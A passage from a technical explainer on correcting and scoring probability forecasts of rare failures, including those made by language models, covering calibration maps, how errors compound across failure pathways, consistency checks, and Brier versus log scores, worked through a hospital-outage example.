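The argument also depends on where the forecasters start. In Peker and Wilkening's example, the forecasters all start at 0.70. If their evidence lowers the average to between 0.50 and 0.70, extremizing away from 0.50 raises the forecast again, against the evidence.

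With rare failures, the error is in the opposite direction and can be much larger. Suppose that 1% of hospitals have an outage each year, and that two analysts find independent warning signs at one hospital. Each sign alone would raise the probability of an outage there to 0.05, and together they raise it to about 0.22. The average of the two forecasts is 0.05, and a slope of 1.73 reduces it to 0.006, which is below the base rate of 0.01.

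The solution is to extremize away from the shared starting point:

new log-odds = s + a × (old log-odds − s),

where s is the log-odds of the starting point. With a starting point of 0.01 and a slope of 1.73, the hospital's 0.05 becomes 0.15. This is Platt scaling with an intercept of (1 − a) × s, so fitted Platt scaling can learn a suitable starting point from past outcomes. Peker and Wilkening have a method for cases without past outcomes. They ask each forecaster to predict the others' average forecast as well and estimate the starting point from both answers. In experiments with questions about general knowledge, sport and art prices, it generally improved calibration relative to several other ways of combining forecasts. The forecasters were people, and the questions were not about rare failures.

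### Beta calibration, histogram binning and isotonic regression

Platt scaling uses the same slope at both ends of the scale. Beta calibration, which Kull and colleagues introduced in 2017, allows two:

new log-odds = a × ln p − b × ln(1 − p) + c.

When p is close to 0, ln(1 − p) is nearly zero, so a controls the low end. Similarly, b controls the high end, and c shifts all the forecasts up or down. If a and b are equal, the formula reduces to Platt scaling. For example, with a = 1, b = 1.73 and c = 0, 0.95 becomes 0.994, while 0.05 stays at about 0.05. Sinaga and Nair describe the method as particularly effective for extreme probabilities. Its advantage for failures is that the high forecasts need not determine how the low ones are corrected. But the method requires estimating three numbers, and a depends mainly on the low forecasts, so its estimate will be unreliable if few of those events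 happened.

Histogram binning assumes no formula for the curve. The analyst sorts the forecasts into bins and replaces each forecast with the observed frequency in its bin:

new probability = events in the bin / forecasts in the bin.

Binning requires a separate estimate for each bin. Suppose the lowest bin has 50 forecasts and the true failure rate is 0.01. The chance of seeing no failures is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, and the correction would then change every forecast in the bin to zero. One failure would change them all to 0.02. The corrected probability can never be 0.01, because a rate estimated from 50 forecasts must be a multiple of 0.02. Binning also removes any difference between forecasts in the same bin, and by chance it can give a higher bin a lower corrected probability than the bin below it.

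Isotonic regression prevents such reversals. It finds the probabilities that minimise the squared error on the fitting data, provided that they never decrease as the original forecasts increase. The number of steps depends on the data. A small invented example shows how it works:

| Original forecast | Event happened? | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | no | 0 |
| 0.05 | yes | 0.33 |
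| 0.08 | no | 0.33 |
| 0.10 | no | 0.33 |
| 0.30 | yes | 1 |

The procedure starts with the outcomes, 0, 1, 0, 0 and 1. The 1 at a forecast of 0.05 comes before two zeros, which would make the curve fall, so the procedure replaces all three with their average, one third. Five forecasts are too few to fit a map, but a larger dataset can have the same problem at the ends. Every forecast below the lowest one whose event happened becomes zero. If one of those forecasts is for a step in a failure pathway, the whole pathway's probability becomes zero too.

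Isotonic regression can fit curves that Platt scaling would miss, so it benefits more from large datasets. With few failures, an analyst can at least avoid corrected probabilities of zero by adding imaginary cases to each bin or step, as in the previous section's formula for combining model estimates with data. The corrected probability will depend partly on the failure rate chosen for those imaginary cases.

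### The AIA Forecaster's corrections

Alur and colleagues compared several corrections on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark of questions about future events. One question, which they describe as representative, was whether an infrastructure disaster costing more than $1 billion would be widely attributed to an AI cyberattack before 2025. Others were about share prices, weather and chess ratings. The results are therefore evidence about forecasts of events, only some of which are failures. The team did not ask for failure pathways or the probabilities of their steps.

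They ran the forecaster ten times per question and corrected the average. For the fitted maps, they used leave-one-out fitting.

| Correction | Brier score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1140 |
| Platt scaling, fixed slope of 1.73 | 0.1076 |
| Platt scaling, fitted | 0.1071 |
| Extremized average of log-odds, slope of 1.73 | 0.1085 |
| Isotonic regression, fitted | 0.1097 |
| Straight line, fitted | 0.1119 |

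The fixed slope lowered the score by about 6%. Fitting Platt scaling to the same benchmark lowered it by only another 0.0005, and without confidence intervals there is little reason to treat that difference as real. Isotonic regression improved the score less, possibly because 497 cases are too few to fit such a flexible map. The fitted scores may be somewhat optimistic because the questions were not split by time. They also come from the same benchmark used for fitting, and the same methods produced smaller improvements when the team fitted them on another dataset.

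The largest improvements came from forecasts between 0.60 and 0.80, followed by those between 0.20 and 0.40. This pattern would be expected from the formula, because a slope hardly changes forecasts near 0.50, and forecasts already close to 0 or 1 have little squared error left to remove. In explaining the pattern, Alur and colleagues mention a change from 0.497 to 0.381, but a slope of 1.73 alone would move 0.497 only to 0.495.

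The average Brier score can even improve when a correction makes the low forecasts worse. Suppose a slope of 1.73 is applied to seven forecasts, one at 0.70 and six at 0.05. It raises the first to 0.81, which is the true probability of that event, but the other six were already correct. The expected squared error falls by 0.0126 on the first forecast and rises by a total of 0.0116 on the others. The expected average score therefore improves, although the correction has lowered six of the seven forecasts to about an eighth of their true values.

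The benchmark also provides little help in choosing between slopes that have very different effects on rare events. The best slope for the AIA Forecaster on these questions was 2.27, though its advantage over 1.73 was modest. Alur and colleagues did not adopt it, to avoid fitting their system too closely to one benchmark. A slope of 2.27 turns a probability of 0.05 into 0.001, about a fifth of what a slope of 1.73 gives.

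The reason the correction worked is also uncertain. Alur and colleagues attribute the need for it to hedging, which they think probably comes from training models on human feedback. In one case, OpenAI's o3 estimated a chance of more than 99% that a swimming record would stand in any given week, then lowered its forecast from 98% to 97% to allow for unknown risks. But the best slope for superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, was 1.72. Superforecasters weren't trained the way chatbots are, so part of the need for extremizing may come from the questions in this benchmark or from combining forecasts, since each of their forecasts was the median of about eight people's answers.

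### Correcting judgements of scientific evidence

The models in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* needed a different kind of correction. They read up to 16 earlier experimental results and gave the probability that another experiment would support a biological hypothesis. The test had 2,000 questions in each of three domains: drug effects on genes, genes that cancer cells need to survive, and links between genetic variants and human traits. By design, half of the hypotheses had support.

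The researchers fitted Platt scaling separately for each model and domain, using cross-fitting with random halves. The next table averages the results over the three domains. Calibration error here is a smoothed measure related to ECE that needs no bins. AUROC, which measures ranking, is the chance that a randomly chosen supported hypothesis gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen unsupported one, so 0.50 is no better than guessing.

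| Model | Brier score, before → after | Calibration error, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, answering directly | 0.334 → 0.232 | 0.310 → 0.060 | 0.661 → 0.658 |
| Qwen3, reasoning first | 0.297 → 0.215 | 0.270 → 0.028 | 0.704 → 0.703 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 → 0.206 | 0.260 → 0.024 | 0.737 → 0.736 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 → 0.200 | 0.239 → 0.031 | 0.752 → 0.751 |

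Before correction, all four models had worse Brier scores than a constant forecast of 0.50, which scores 0.25. After correction, all four beat that constant forecast, and their calibration error fell by a factor of 5 to 11. The ranking of forecasts changed slightly, only because each half of the questions had its own correction map, so two forecasts from different halves could change places.

These models had mostly given hypotheses too low a probability of being supported. An intercept can raise such forecasts. A slope of 1.73 on its own might well have done harm, because extremizing away from 0.50 would have pushed any forecast below 0.50 even lower. Telling the models to start from a probability of 0.50 improved calibration a little but made their ranking worse. Alur and colleagues likewise found that changing the prompt did little to reduce hedging.

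This is good evidence that a simple map can remove a large and consistent error when labelled cases from the same domain are available. It is much weaker evidence about rare failures, because each half of a domain's data had about 500 supported hypotheses, while a hospital analyst is unlikely to have even 50 outages. Because the data were split at random, the test also could not show whether the correction would last as conditions changed. The researchers treat the results as a measure of how much a correction could achieve, because the procedure needs outcomes from the domain where it will be used.

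### Correcting the forecast with the question in view

Once a map has removed most of the calibration error, the remaining differences between models come mainly from how well they rank cases. After Platt scaling, Qwen3 answering directly still scored 0.232, not far below the 0.25 of a constant forecast. A classifier the researchers trained on the same kind of evidence scored 0.171 after the same correction. A monotone map can't close this gap because it never reverses the order of two forecasts.

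*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* introduces the Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator, a small language model with about a billion parameters, based on Meta's Llama 3.2. It takes the text of a question and another model's forecast as input, so it can correct two forecasts of 0.10 differently if the questions differ.

Its output is a distribution over possible probabilities. In the simplest version this is a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The corrected forecast is the mean of the distribution,

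p = α / (α + β),

and its spread indicates how uncertain that forecast is. With α = 3 and β = 2, the mean is 0.60 and the standard deviation 0.20. With α = 30 and β = 20, the mean is the same but the standard deviation is only 0.07. In practice, the calibrator combines five such curves, so that it can represent divided opinion.

A single outcome cannot distinguish between those two curves, because the log score depends only on the mean. The researchers therefore trained the calibrator on human forecasts as well. For each question they minimised

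−ln P(outcome) + KL(human forecasts ‖ predicted distribution),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the previous section. The forecasting site Metaculus supplied the distribution of its users' forecasts. For the prediction market Polymarket, the team used the range of prices while each market was open, which measures how opinion moved over time more than how much traders disagreed.

The team split the dataset's 11,355 questions by time. They trained the calibrator on the 7,824 questions resolved before April 2025. They used another 1,917, resolved between April and July, to choose among versions of the calibrator and fit the Platt baseline. The test used the 1,614 questions resolved between August 2025 and January 2026, after every model's training data ended. Testing on later questions is stricter than using random halves or leave-one-out fitting. The table shows the results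 for two of the models whose forecasts the team corrected.

| Correction | Claude Sonnet 4: Brier | ECE | AUROC | Qwen3-8B: Brier | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.146 | 0.104 | 0.723 | 0.185 | 0.164 | 0.633 |
| Platt scaling | 0.129 | 0.034 | 0.723 | 0.151 | 0.094 | 0.633 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.129 | 0.038 | 0.724 | 0.141 | 0.054 | 0.638 |
| Calibrator, outcomes only | 0.128 | 0.036 | 0.732 | 0.138 | 0.044 | 0.662 |
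| Calibrator, outcomes and human forecasts | 0.125 | 0.027 | 0.742 | 0.137 | 0.050 | 0.673 |

For Claude Sonnet 4, Platt scaling achieved about four-fifths of the calibrator's improvement in Brier score with two fitted numbers. The calibrator also improved ranking modestly, which neither Platt scaling nor isotonic regression could do. For Qwen3-8B, the calibrator did much better than Platt scaling but only slightly better than isotonic regression. Platt scaling may have been at a disadvantage here because the team applied it to raw probabilities rather than log-odds.

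The original forecasts in this test were overconfident, whereas the AIA Forecaster's were too cautious. Applying the AIA Forecaster's slope of 1.73 here would probably have moved many forecasts in the wrong direction. Even within event forecasting, an analyst has to determine the direction of the correction from the forecaster's own record.

The calibrator depends heavily on the forecast it receives. With Claude Sonnet 4's forecast, its Brier score was 0.126 and its AUROC was 0.744, compared with 0.140 and 0.650 without a forecast. Adding the reasoning behind the forecast made almost no difference. The calibrator's errors increased as its predicted distribution widened, so this measure of its uncertainty was a much more reliable guide to errors than the forecasting model's stated confidence.

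The human crowd still did far better, with a Brier score of 0.061. Much of the calibrator's advantage with Claude Sonnet 4 came from training on the crowd's forecasts, and such forecasts are seldom available for failure pathways. When trained on outcomes alone, the calibrator was only 0.001 better than Platt scaling in Brier score for that model, though its ranking was still slightly better.

In principle, a calibrator given the result of a hospital's last backup test could learn to use it to correct the forecast for unusable backups, but only if its training data contained enough hospitals with failed tests and known outcomes.

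## From corrected steps to the probability of the whole failure

An analyst with a calibration map can correct each step's probability and then multiply, or multiply first and then correct the product, but the two methods give different answers. The slope of 1.73 that Alur and colleagues used changes the hospital's step probabilities from 0.30, 0.40 and 0.10 to about 0.187, 0.331 and 0.022, which multiply to 0.00135. Applying the same slope once, to the pathway's original probability of 0.012, gives 0.00048, just over a third as much.

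### Correcting before or after multiplying

A slope a turns a probability p into

pᵃ / [pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ].

The numerator comes to about 0.00047 with either method, so the difference is all in the denominators. Those of the three steps are 0.66, 0.62 and 0.85, which multiply to 0.35, while the denominator for the whole pathway is 0.98. Put simply, a slope has little effect near 0.50, and the steps are closer to 0.50 than their product is. The gap can be much larger than in the hospital example:

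| Steps | Product, uncorrected | Steps corrected, then multiplied | Product corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.40 and 0.10 | 0.012 | 0.00135 | 0.00048 |
| Ten steps at 0.50 | 0.00098 | 0.00098 | 0.000006 |
| Five steps at 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.22 |

In the last row, the two methods move the estimate in opposite directions because each step is likely but the whole pathway is unlikely.

When the correction includes an intercept, correcting each step can give a lower probability for the whole failure than correcting the whole-failure probability directly. For example, an intercept of −0.69 halves the odds. Applying it once to the whole-failure probability of 0.012 gives 0.0060, while applying it to each of the three steps and multiplying the results gives 0.0023.

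Neither order is right in general, because a map corrects the errors of the kind of forecast it was fitted to. Alur and colleagues tested their slope on forecasts of whole events, so their results are weak evidence that it suits conditional step probabilities. To correct steps, an analyst needs to know what happened at each step in the cases that reached it. In the first section's example of 1,000 hospitals, a year's records would contain 1,420 such observations across the three steps, and the step would have happened in 432 of them. But the records would have to include intrusions that didn't lead to a failure, which hospitals may never notice. Also, about 70% of the observations would concern the first step, so a single map fitted to all of them would mostly reflect how well the model estimates intrusions.

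To correct whole pathways, the analyst needs only the final outcomes and an investigation of each outage to establish which pathway it followed. The same 1,000 hospitals would have only 12 of these outages, and even fewer if the true probability were closer to the corrected figures. A probability of 0.00135 implies 1.35 outages a year among 1,000 hospitals, and 0.00048 implies about half an outage, so the analyst could hardly distinguish the two from one year's count.

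Step data are more plentiful, but calibrated steps do not guarantee a calibrated product. Suppose half of all hospitals have weak defences and half have strong ones. A model judges the chance of an intrusion correctly for both kinds, but it gives the same probability of spread, 0.43, to every hospital:

| Defences | Intrusion, stated / true | Spread, stated / true | Both, stated / true |
|---|---|---|---|
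| Weak | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.43 / 0.50 | 0.22 / 0.25 |
| Strong | 0.10 / 0.10 | 0.43 / 0.10 | 0.043 / 0.010 |

The forecasts of spread are calibrated. Five out of six hospitals with an intrusion have weak defences, so the intruder's access spreads in 43% of intrusions overall. Yet the product of the two steps' probabilities is more than four times too high for hospitals with strong defences. A map fitted to each step separately would leave the forecasts unchanged, and the error could be detected only from outcomes for the two steps together.

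### How errors multiply

If each step's probability is off by some factor, the pathway's probability is off by the product of those factors. When every step is twice too high, the probability of a three-step pathway is eight times too high, and that of a ten-step pathway is 1,024 times too high. Errors in different directions partly cancel. If each of three steps is independently equally likely to be double or half its true value, the pathway's probability is off by a factor of eight in a quarter of cases and by a factor of two in the rest. The estimates are still too high by a factor of 1.95 on average, because doubling a number adds more than halving it subtracts.

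A language model that writes all the steps of a pathway may well make the same kind of error in each, so there is less reason to expect the errors to cancel out. Errors that don't cancel can compound as the number of steps grows. If a forecaster never gives a step a probability above 0.95, multiplying the probabilities of twenty steps cannot give more than 0.36, however certain each step really is.

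An error of a given size also matters more at an unlikely step than at a likely one. Raising a step from 0.90 to 0.95 raises the pathway's probability by about 6%, whereas raising one from 0.01 to 0.06 multiplies it by six. Evidence about the least likely steps is therefore usually the most useful, although these are often the late steps with the fewest past cases.

### Shared causes

As Jahanian explains, an analyst can multiply the ordinary probabilities of two events only if the events are independent. Suppose the hospital keeps two backups, each unusable with probability 0.10. If they fail independently, both are unusable with probability 0.01.

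Now suppose that a tenth of each backup's failures have a shared cause, such as a stolen administrator password that lets an intruder erase both. The shared cause has a probability of 0.01, and each backup fails for its own reasons with probability 0.09. The probability of losing both is then about

0.01 + 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.018,

or nearly twice as high. A third backup of the same kind would appear to reduce the risk to 0.001, but with the shared cause it would still be about 0.011.

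The error is larger for more reliable equipment. In Jahanian's safety system, each of the two valves is out of action with probability 0.0066, and multiplying gives 0.000043 for both. If a tenth of the valves' failures had a shared cause, that probability would be about 0.0007, 16 times higher. This pair accounts for most of the system's risk, so the system's failure probability would rise by a similar factor.

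Correcting the individual probabilities does not help, because each backup does fail 10% of the time. The analyst also needs the probability that the second backup is unusable given that the first one is, which is 0.18 here. An analyst can ask a model for this probability directly by stating the first failure in the prompt. If a model has given only separate probabilities, the analyst can still set an upper limit on the pathway's probability, because no pathway can be more likely than its least likely step. For the two backups that limit is 0.10, ten times the estimate that assumes the failures are independent.

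Dependence matters much less for alternatives. The probability that at least one backup is unusable is 0.19 if the backups are independent and about 0.18 with the shared cause.

### Pathways that nobody listed

Even if every listed pathway has the right probability, their total will be too low if the list is incomplete. People are poor at allowing for this. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied how people judge a fault tree for a car that fails to start. One group of experienced mechanics saw a tree with seven main branches:

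- insufficient battery charge
- a defective starting system
- a defective ignition system
- a defective fuel system
- other engine problems
- mischief or vandalism
- all other problems

One group of mechanics imagined 100 cars that would not start and estimated how many belonged to each branch of the tree. A second group saw the tree with three branches missing. The cases from those branches should have moved to "all other problems", but that category grew only half as much as it should have. People who were not mechanics allowed for even less of what was missing.

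The experiment compared people's estimates with those of people who saw the full tree, rather than with records of real breakdowns. It therefore shows that the list changed people's estimates, but it doesn't establish how often cars fail for each reason.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible explanations, which they called availability, ambiguity and credibility. The best way to reduce the error depends on which explanation is right. If people fail to think of causes they cannot see, asking them to search for more should help. If they trust the tree because it looks like an expert's work, warning them that it may be incomplete might help more.

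Copilot's first fault tree for EDF's engineers had a similar gap, but it included no probability for "all other problems". An analyst can test a language model's estimates for that category by repeating the 1978 experiment, giving the model the full list in one session and a shortened list in another. The test needs no outage records because it compares the model's estimates with each other.

The analyst can use outage records to estimate the share of outages that the lists miss. Suppose a model listed the likely pathways for 1,000 hospitals at the start of a year, and 50 of the hospitals then had an outage. If 32 outages followed a listed pathway and 18 did not, the lists missed 36%. If the probabilities on a new list add up to 0.032, the overall probability of an outage would then be 0.032 / (1 − 0.36), or 0.050. The model must write its lists before the outages happen, because a model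 that already knew the causes could make its lists look more complete than they would otherwise be. The missed share is also uncertain by about seven percentage points with 50 outages, and it may change when attackers find a new method.

### Why splitting an event raises its probability

A longer list reduces omissions, but it can make the total too high. In *Fault Trees*, people gave a branch more importance when they saw it split into two. Adding detail to the tree as a whole, or within some branches, had only small effects.

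*Support Theory* (1994) offers an explanation. According to this theory, people judge descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems, and the judged probability of A against its alternative B is

support for A / (support for A + support for B).

Brenner and Koehler distinguish an implicit description, such as "an outage", from an explicit one that lists its components, such as "an outage caused by an intrusion, a faulty update, a power failure or anything else". Listing the components, which psychologists call unpacking, increases the support for the event. If the short description has a support of 1 and "no outage" has a support of 19, the judged probability of an outage is 1/20, or 0.05. If the list increases the support for an outage to 2, the probability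 rises to 2/21, or about 0.095, although the event is the same.

The experiments in *Support Theory* confirmed its main predictions. Unpacking an event raised its judged probability, and unpacking the alternative lowered it. The judged probabilities of an event and its opposite added up to 1, but when there were more than two possibilities, the total was more than 1. The effect was weaker when people judged frequencies, which is a reason to ask how many of 1,000 similar hospitals would have an outage.

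Reluctance to give very low probabilities would have a similar effect. If a forecaster never goes below 0.01, the implied probability that at least one of fifty independent pathways occurs will be 0.39 or higher, even if most of them are nearly impossible.

Omission and unpacking push the total in opposite directions, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. An analyst who fits a calibration map to totals from lists of five pathways should therefore not use it on totals from lists of twenty.

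### Checking forecasts against each other

Some of these errors can be detected before the outcome is known. If a model gives an outage a probability of 0.05 and no outage 0.90, at least one of the numbers must be wrong. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which language models' forecasts for an event and its opposite did not add up to 1, and in which their forecasts of sports records rose and fell over time, although the records could only move in one direction. It also cites a 2024 study that proposed evaluating forecasters with such consistency checks and found that more consistent forecasts tended to be more accurate.

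Their own method uses three kinds of constraint:

- **Complements:** the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1.
- **Partitions:** if exactly one of several events must happen, their probabilities must add up to 1.
- **Nesting:** if one event implies another, it cannot be the more likely of the two.

For the hospital, nesting means that an intrusion must be at least as likely as an intrusion that spreads, which must be at least as likely as an outage by that route. The method doesn't require the probability of the whole pathway to equal the product of its step probabilities. A model could give these three events probabilities of 0.30, 0.12 and 0.10 and pass the nesting check, although its step probabilities imply 0.012 for the last one. An analyst can check this separately by asking the model for the whole pathway's probability and comparing it with the product.

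Yuan and colleagues started with questions from ForecastBench about subjects such as sport, economics and elections, so their results concern event forecasting, not failure pathways. For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote related ones that fitted the constraints, giving groups of about seven. GPT-5.1, with web search, forecast each question separately and gave its reasons. The team then trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to read each group of forecasts and reasons and produce new probabilities. In training, they gave about equal weight to the Brier score, the size of the inconsistencies and the distance from the original forecasts.

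The team split the data by time. The training questions were released between March 2025 and mid-February 2026 and resolved before March 2026. The team used questions from March and April to choose the model version, then tested it on 243 prediction-market questions and 1,344 dataset-based questions, all released between 10 May and 5 July 2026. The two groups have equal weight in the scores.

The new forecasts had a Brier score of 0.138, 9.3% better than the originals' 0.152. Violations of the three constraints fell by 82–90%. The table compares these results with those of other methods and of versions of the model with one component removed. Its figures are changes from the original forecasts, and negative numbers are better.

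| Method | Brier score | Errors in sums | Errors in nesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Trained without a penalty for inconsistency | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Trained on ten runs of one question, not on related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| Trained without the forecaster's reasons | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Average of ten runs, no training | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
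| Projection | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to satisfy the constraints | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

Consistency seems to have contributed little to the improvement in accuracy. The model's Brier score was about as good without the penalty for inconsistency, or without seeing related questions, and neither difference was statistically significant. The model's lead over a plain average of ten runs was not significant either. Most of the gain disappeared when the team removed the forecaster's reasons, which suggests that it came largely from learning from past outcomes how to weigh those reasons. A fixed slope of 1.73 made these forecasts slightly worse.

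Projection, the simplest repair, adjusts the forecasts to satisfy every constraint while keeping the sum of squared changes as small as possible. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a forecaster gives a candidate a 0.40 chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 0.50 chance of winning by at least 5%. Projection changes both to 0.45. This improves both forecasts if the true probabilities are 0.50 and 0.40. If they are 0.40 and 0.30, projection makes the first forecast worse, because it was already right.

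Over a whole group of related questions, projection can never increase the total squared error, because the actual outcomes always satisfy the constraints. But the total can hide a large error in a small probability. Suppose a model gives these four possibilities for a hospital's year, which should add up to 1 but add up to 1.04:

| Outcome | Original | After projection | After dividing by 1.04 |
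|---|---|---|---|
| Outage through an intrusion | 0.012 | 0.002 | 0.0115 |
| Outage through a faulty update | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.019 |
| Outage from another cause | 0.018 | 0.008 | 0.017 |
| No outage | 0.990 | 0.980 | 0.952 |

Projection subtracts 0.01 from each number, which hardly affects "no outage" but reduces the probability of the intrusion pathway to a sixth of its value. Dividing by the total keeps the ratios between the pathways. Both repairs give consistent probabilities, but projection puts the probability of an outage at 0.020, while dividing by the total puts it at 0.048.

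The results also allow a rough test of support theory's pattern in a language model. Yuan and colleagues do not report the average sum of GPT-5.1's original probabilities, but their figures imply it. In one comparison, they multiplied every forecast by a constant, which multiplies nesting errors by the same constant. Those errors fell from 0.01857 to 0.01765, so the constant was 0.951. They also report the average squared gap between the sums and 1, before and after the change. Combining these gaps with the constant gives an average sum of about 1.03 for an event and its opposite, and about 1.28 for partitions into three or more events.

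*Support Theory* describes this pattern in people, but hedging, which moves forecasts toward 0.50, could also produce it. Hedging leaves the sum for an event and its opposite at 1, but if a model gave 0.32 to each of four events that should have a probability of 0.25, the sum would be 1.28. A direct test would be to ask a model for the probability of the same event with and without a list of its components.

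### Consistent but miscalibrated

Probabilities can be consistent with each other and still not match outcomes. A model that gives every hospital a 0.01 probability of an outage and a 0.99 probability of no outage is consistent even if 5% of the hospitals have one. Similarly, a pathway's step probabilities can multiply correctly to the probability of the whole failure even if each is twice as high as it should be.

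Correcting calibration can also make probabilities inconsistent with each other. Suppose an outage has three possible causes, with probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 that add up to 1. A slope of 1.73 changes them to 0.50, 0.19 and 0.08, which add up to only 0.77. Similarly, the hospital's corrected steps imply a pathway probability of 0.00135, but correcting the pathway separately gives 0.00048. An analyst can avoid such conflicts by correcting the probabilities at the level with the best outcome data and recalculating the others from them. If that level is the whole pathway, however, its corrected probability does not determine which steps should change.

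## Scoring forecasts of rare and costly events

Consistency checks can catch some errors in advance, but evaluators need outcomes to tell whether a model's probabilities were too high or too low. They then have to score the probabilities against those outcomes, and a scoring method that works well for ordinary events can favour forecasters who ignore rare failures.

Suppose a hospital's true probability of an outage next year is 0.01. One forecaster says 0 and another says 0.03. If p is the true probability and f is the forecast, the expected Brier score is

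p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

The first term is the same for every forecaster, so the ranking depends on the second, which is the penalty for being wrong. This penalty is 0.0001 for the forecast of 0 and 0.0004 for the forecast of 0.03, so the forecaster who denies the risk gets the better score.

The log score reverses this ranking. Its expected penalty is

p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − f)],

which is infinite for a forecast of 0 and about 0.009 for one of 0.03.

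| Forecast, when the truth is 0.01 | Brier penalty | Log penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | infinite |
| 0.001 | 0.00008 | 0.014 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 0.0004 | 0.009 |
| 0.10 | 0.0081 | 0.071 |

When an event is rare, the log score penalizes a tenfold underestimate of its probability much less than a tenfold overestimate. If the true probability is 0.01, the expected penalty relative to forecasting 0.01 is 0.014 for a forecast of 0.001 and 0.071 for a forecast of 0.10. A forecast would have to be as low as about 0.000003 to score as badly as 0.10.

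Averaging over a large benchmark makes errors on rare events even harder to see. If 100 of 1,000 questions concern failures with a true probability of 0.01, answering 0 instead of 0.01 to all of them raises the expected average Brier score by only 0.00001. The fixed slope of 1.73 improved the AIA Forecaster's average by 0.0064, which is 640 times as much.

### Jewson's case against the Brier score

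Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, argues that meteorologists should stop using the Brier score. He compares forecasts of 0 and 0.25 for an event with a probability of 1/10. The forecast of 0 has the better expected Brier score, by 1/80, but Jewson considers it a disaster because any occurrence of the event refutes it, while he considers 0.25 merely inexact. A forecast of 0 also scores better than one of 1/400 when the event's probability is 1/1000. He recommends ranking forecasts by their likelihood, which is the probability they gave to everything that happened. This amounts to using the log score.

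Jewson accepts that he cannot prove this mathematically and is appealing to intuition. He also limits the argument to people who don't yet know what decisions they will base on the forecasts. Those who do know can compare forecasts by the quality of the resulting decisions.

The main reply is that the Brier score remains proper. *Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) gives short proofs for both scores. If p is the event's probability and f is the forecast, the expected Brier score is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², and its derivative with respect to f is 2(f − p). The expected score is therefore lowest, and best, only when f equals p, so a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.01 should expect a worse score from forecasting 0. In Jewson's example both forecasts are wrong, and a forecast of 0.10 would have a better expected score than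 either.

But real forecasts are almost always somewhat wrong, and properness does not determine how to rank two wrong forecasts. The Brier score ranks them by their absolute distance from the true probability, so a forecast of 0 scores better than any forecast more than twice the true probability. In *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2012), Reason Machete writes that there is no clear criterion for preferring one proper score to another, and he works out how several of them treat errors of equal size. If the true probability is 0.01, the Brier score treats 0.005 and 0.015 as equally bad. The log score favours 0.015, the more uncertain forecast, while the spherical score favours 0.005.

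Jewson also overstates the case for the likelihood. He writes that it favours the forecast of 0.25 in every sample, but this is true only if the event happens at least once. In a sample without the event, the forecast of 0 has a perfect likelihood of 1. For an event with a probability of 1/1000, about 90% of samples of 100 cases would contain no event, and in all of them a forecast of 0 would do better under either score.

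For failure probabilities, the log score is still the better default, because denying a real risk is usually the worse mistake. Serafini and colleagues suggest it for forecasts that trigger alarms, where overconfidence can lead to deaths, and consider the Brier score suitable where overconfidence is less dangerous. The log score has two practical problems. First, an evaluator who replaces forecasts of zero with a small number also sets the penalty for them. If the failure happens, a zero replaced with 0.001 scores 6.9, and one replaced with 0.000001 scores 13.8, so the replacement should be fixed in advance. Second, a single surprise can change the result. If 12 of 1,000 hospitals have an outage, a constant forecast of 0.012 has a total log score of about 65. Lowering the forecast to 0.000001 for one of those 12 adds 9.4.

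Evaluators need to use a proper score. Earthquake researchers have sometimes ranked models by a gambling score, in which a forecaster's reward depends on how its probability compares with the average across all forecasters. Serafini and colleagues prove that this score is improper with three or more forecasters. It is also improper when researchers rank several models by their winnings against a common reference model. If the true probability is 0.001 and the reference model gives 0.004, a forecast of 0 has a higher expected reward than a forecast of 0.001. Subtracting the reference model's Brier or log score from each model's score avoids this problem, because it changes every model's score by the same amount.

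### When almost every forecast is in the lowest bin

Binning is another reason expected calibration error hides poor forecasts of rare failures. With ten equal-width bins, nearly all failure probabilities fall into the first. The measure compares only each bin's average forecast with its observed failure rate, so forecasts that are too low can cancel out others that are too high.

Suppose a model gives 500 hospitals an outage probability of 0.002 and another 500 a probability of 0.022, which implies 12 outages in total. If six outages happen in each group and both groups fall in the same bin, the ECE is zero. Yet the lower forecasts were six times too low, and the forecasts did not separate safe hospitals from unsafe ones.

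Even an error that does not cancel out looks small in the ECE. The threefold underestimate in an earlier example added only 0.006.

A better display uses bins whose boundaries are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, such as 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, and compares the number of failures in each bin with the number the forecasts implied. The expected number is simply the sum of the probabilities. For the 1,000 hospitals, the result is:

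| Forecast | Hospitals | Expected outages | Observed outages | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 500 | 1 | 6 | 2.2 to 13 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 500 | 11 | 6 | 2.2 to 13 |

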